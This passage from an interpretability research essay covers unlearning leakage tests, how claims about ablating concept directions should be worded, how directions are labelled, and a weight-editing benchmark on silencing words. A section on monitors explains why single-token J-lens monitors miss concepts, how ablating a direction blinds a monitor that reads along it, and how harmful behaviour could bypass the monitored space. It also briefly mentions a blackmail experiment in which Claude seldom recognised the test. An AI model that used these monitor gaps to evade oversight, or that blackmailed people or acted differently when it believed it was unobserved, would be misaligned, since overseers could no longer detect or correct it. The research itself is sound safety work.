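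*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) recommends testing other ways of reaching the same information, such as asking in another language or script. The choice of languages mattered in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), which trained nine models to forget facts using one or more of the six languages in which the models knew them. The average leakage score was 0.553 after training in English alone, 0.196 with the best set of three languages, and 0.137 with all six. But the rate of gibberish rose from 0.031 with English alone to 0.169 with all six.

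Translating a question doesn't always reveal hidden knowledge. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), only 2.95% of ordinary questions translated into seven languages recovered forgotten information. English prompts designed to extract it succeeded 73 to 84% of the time on average, depending on the unlearning method, although the two tests measured leakage differently. A model that passes a translation test may still reveal the information when prompted in the original language with a question designed to extract it.

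These methods change a model's weights through training, so their leakage rates don't carry over to ablations, but the wording problem does. A researcher can correctly say that a complete ablation removed the component along u at that layer, because this follows from the formula. If the only other result is that "dog" no longer appears, the accurate description of the model's behaviour is "not said". To say that the model can no longer use the concept, the researcher needs to show that it fails at tasks that depend on the concept. Saying that the information is gone requires at least that a classifier trained after the edit fails to recover it, and even that classifier might miss information stored in a form it can't read.

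In the blackmail experiment, Claude almost never said the scenario was a test. The claim that it no longer recognized the test is an inference from that result.

### How to label a direction

A label should record how the researcher obtained the direction. "The J-lens vector for 'dog' at layer 40" is clumsier than "the dog direction", but it doesn't suggest that anyone has tested "canine". *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), a study of mathematical concepts, is similarly careful with multi-token names. For "metric space", it uses the first token's vector, calls this a proxy for the concept and reports results for such names separately.

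Tests can justify a label broader than the silenced word. For example, the synonym test by Lin and colleagues supports naming their neurons after the emotion of anger rather than the word "angry", at least for recognition in that model.

### How far to trust a monitor that watches one token

A researcher might watch the J-lens score of a word such as "fake" and flag the text when the score rises. A rise is reason to investigate the text, but a low score is much less informative, because the model may represent the idea through another word or through several tokens, as with "prompt injection".

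Reading out whole phrases helps but still misses many concepts. Gong and colleagues' method, used with the J-lens, ranked the right phrase in the top ten for an average of 36.6% of prompts. Suppose a monitor detects a concept 36.6% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the concept is present in 10% of texts, it is still present in 6.6% of the texts the monitor doesn't flag (0.0634/(0.0634 + 0.9)).

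The phrase readout can show things that the answer doesn't. Gong and colleagues gave a model two similar puzzles, one of which contained a contradiction. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" to both, but the readout contained the phrase "contradiction between the statements" only for the contradictory puzzle. A monitor that checked only for "error" could easily have missed this.

If a researcher removes the direction for "fake", a monitor that measures activation along that direction at the same layer will get zero whatever the model is computing. The monitor has to use other words or another method, preferably at later layers too.

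Gurnee and colleagues consider the J-lens useful for flagging transcripts but insufficient for monitoring. Besides the problem with multi-token concepts, they note that training might turn a harmful behaviour into an automatic routine that bypasses the J-space, as Claude's line-breaking does.

### When silencing only the word is the goal

Researchers sometimes want only lexical scope. *IWIBench* (von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one language model can change another's behaviour by editing its weights directly, without the gradients used in ordinary training. In the lexical inhibition task, the editing model has to stop Gemma 3 4B from using a word and its variants while preserving its factual knowledge. If the word is "dog", Gemma should call a barking domestic animal a "canine" and still classify it as a mammal. Answering "equine" fails because it misidentifies the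 animal.

The score combines success with preservation. If b is the share of target questions that Gemma answers correctly before the edit, e the share afterwards, and r the share of previously correct control answers that survive, then

reward = r × max(0, (e − b)/(1 − b))

An edit that silenced "canine" along with "dog" would lose reward here, but it would count towards success in an experiment on erasing the concept.

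OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.99 on this task at its medium reasoning setting, but 0.50 at the low setting and 0.67 at the high one. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.83, and the three open-weight editors scored zero. The ranking is uncertain because the task has only six target questions, in three sets, and each editor attempted each set once. Gemma already answered one of the six correctly before any edit.

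One of Astra's attempts, to stop Gemma from using "doctor" and "teacher", shows how hard it is to silence a word cleanly. Asked for a common term for a physician, Gemma first switched to "Doc", which would have passed a test that checked only for "doctor". It then switched to the fragment "Phys" and, after further edits, to "physician". For an educator, it went from "Teach" to "Instructor". The final version passed both target questions and kept all 66 previously correct control answers.

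All of Astra's edits changed the matrix that Gemma uses both to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. Changing the row for "doctor" can therefore affect how Gemma processes the word in a prompt as well as how often it outputs it, so the benchmark also tests comprehension. The edits change the weights permanently, so the results don't show that subtracting a direction from the activations would work as well.

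### Why a token-level switch is still a finding

A researcher who finds that removing a direction stops a model from saying "dog" but not "canine" can still claim a causal effect. If removing an equally large component along another direction doesn't stop the model from saying "dog", the first direction affects whether it says that word. A precise claim about that word is also better than a broader claim about the concept, which a test with a synonym would refute.

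If Nanda's objection to the blackmail result is right, a purely lexical edit can have serious consequences for a model's behaviour. The switch between words can also be what a researcher wants to explain, as in a study of why a model writes "doctor" instead of "physician".

The reply is right about causation, but we learn little from some token-level switches. The J-lens selects directions for their effect on a token, so silencing that token mainly confirms that the method works. A result is more interesting when it doesn't follow from the formula, as when removing Claude's "France" vector had different effects at early and late layers.
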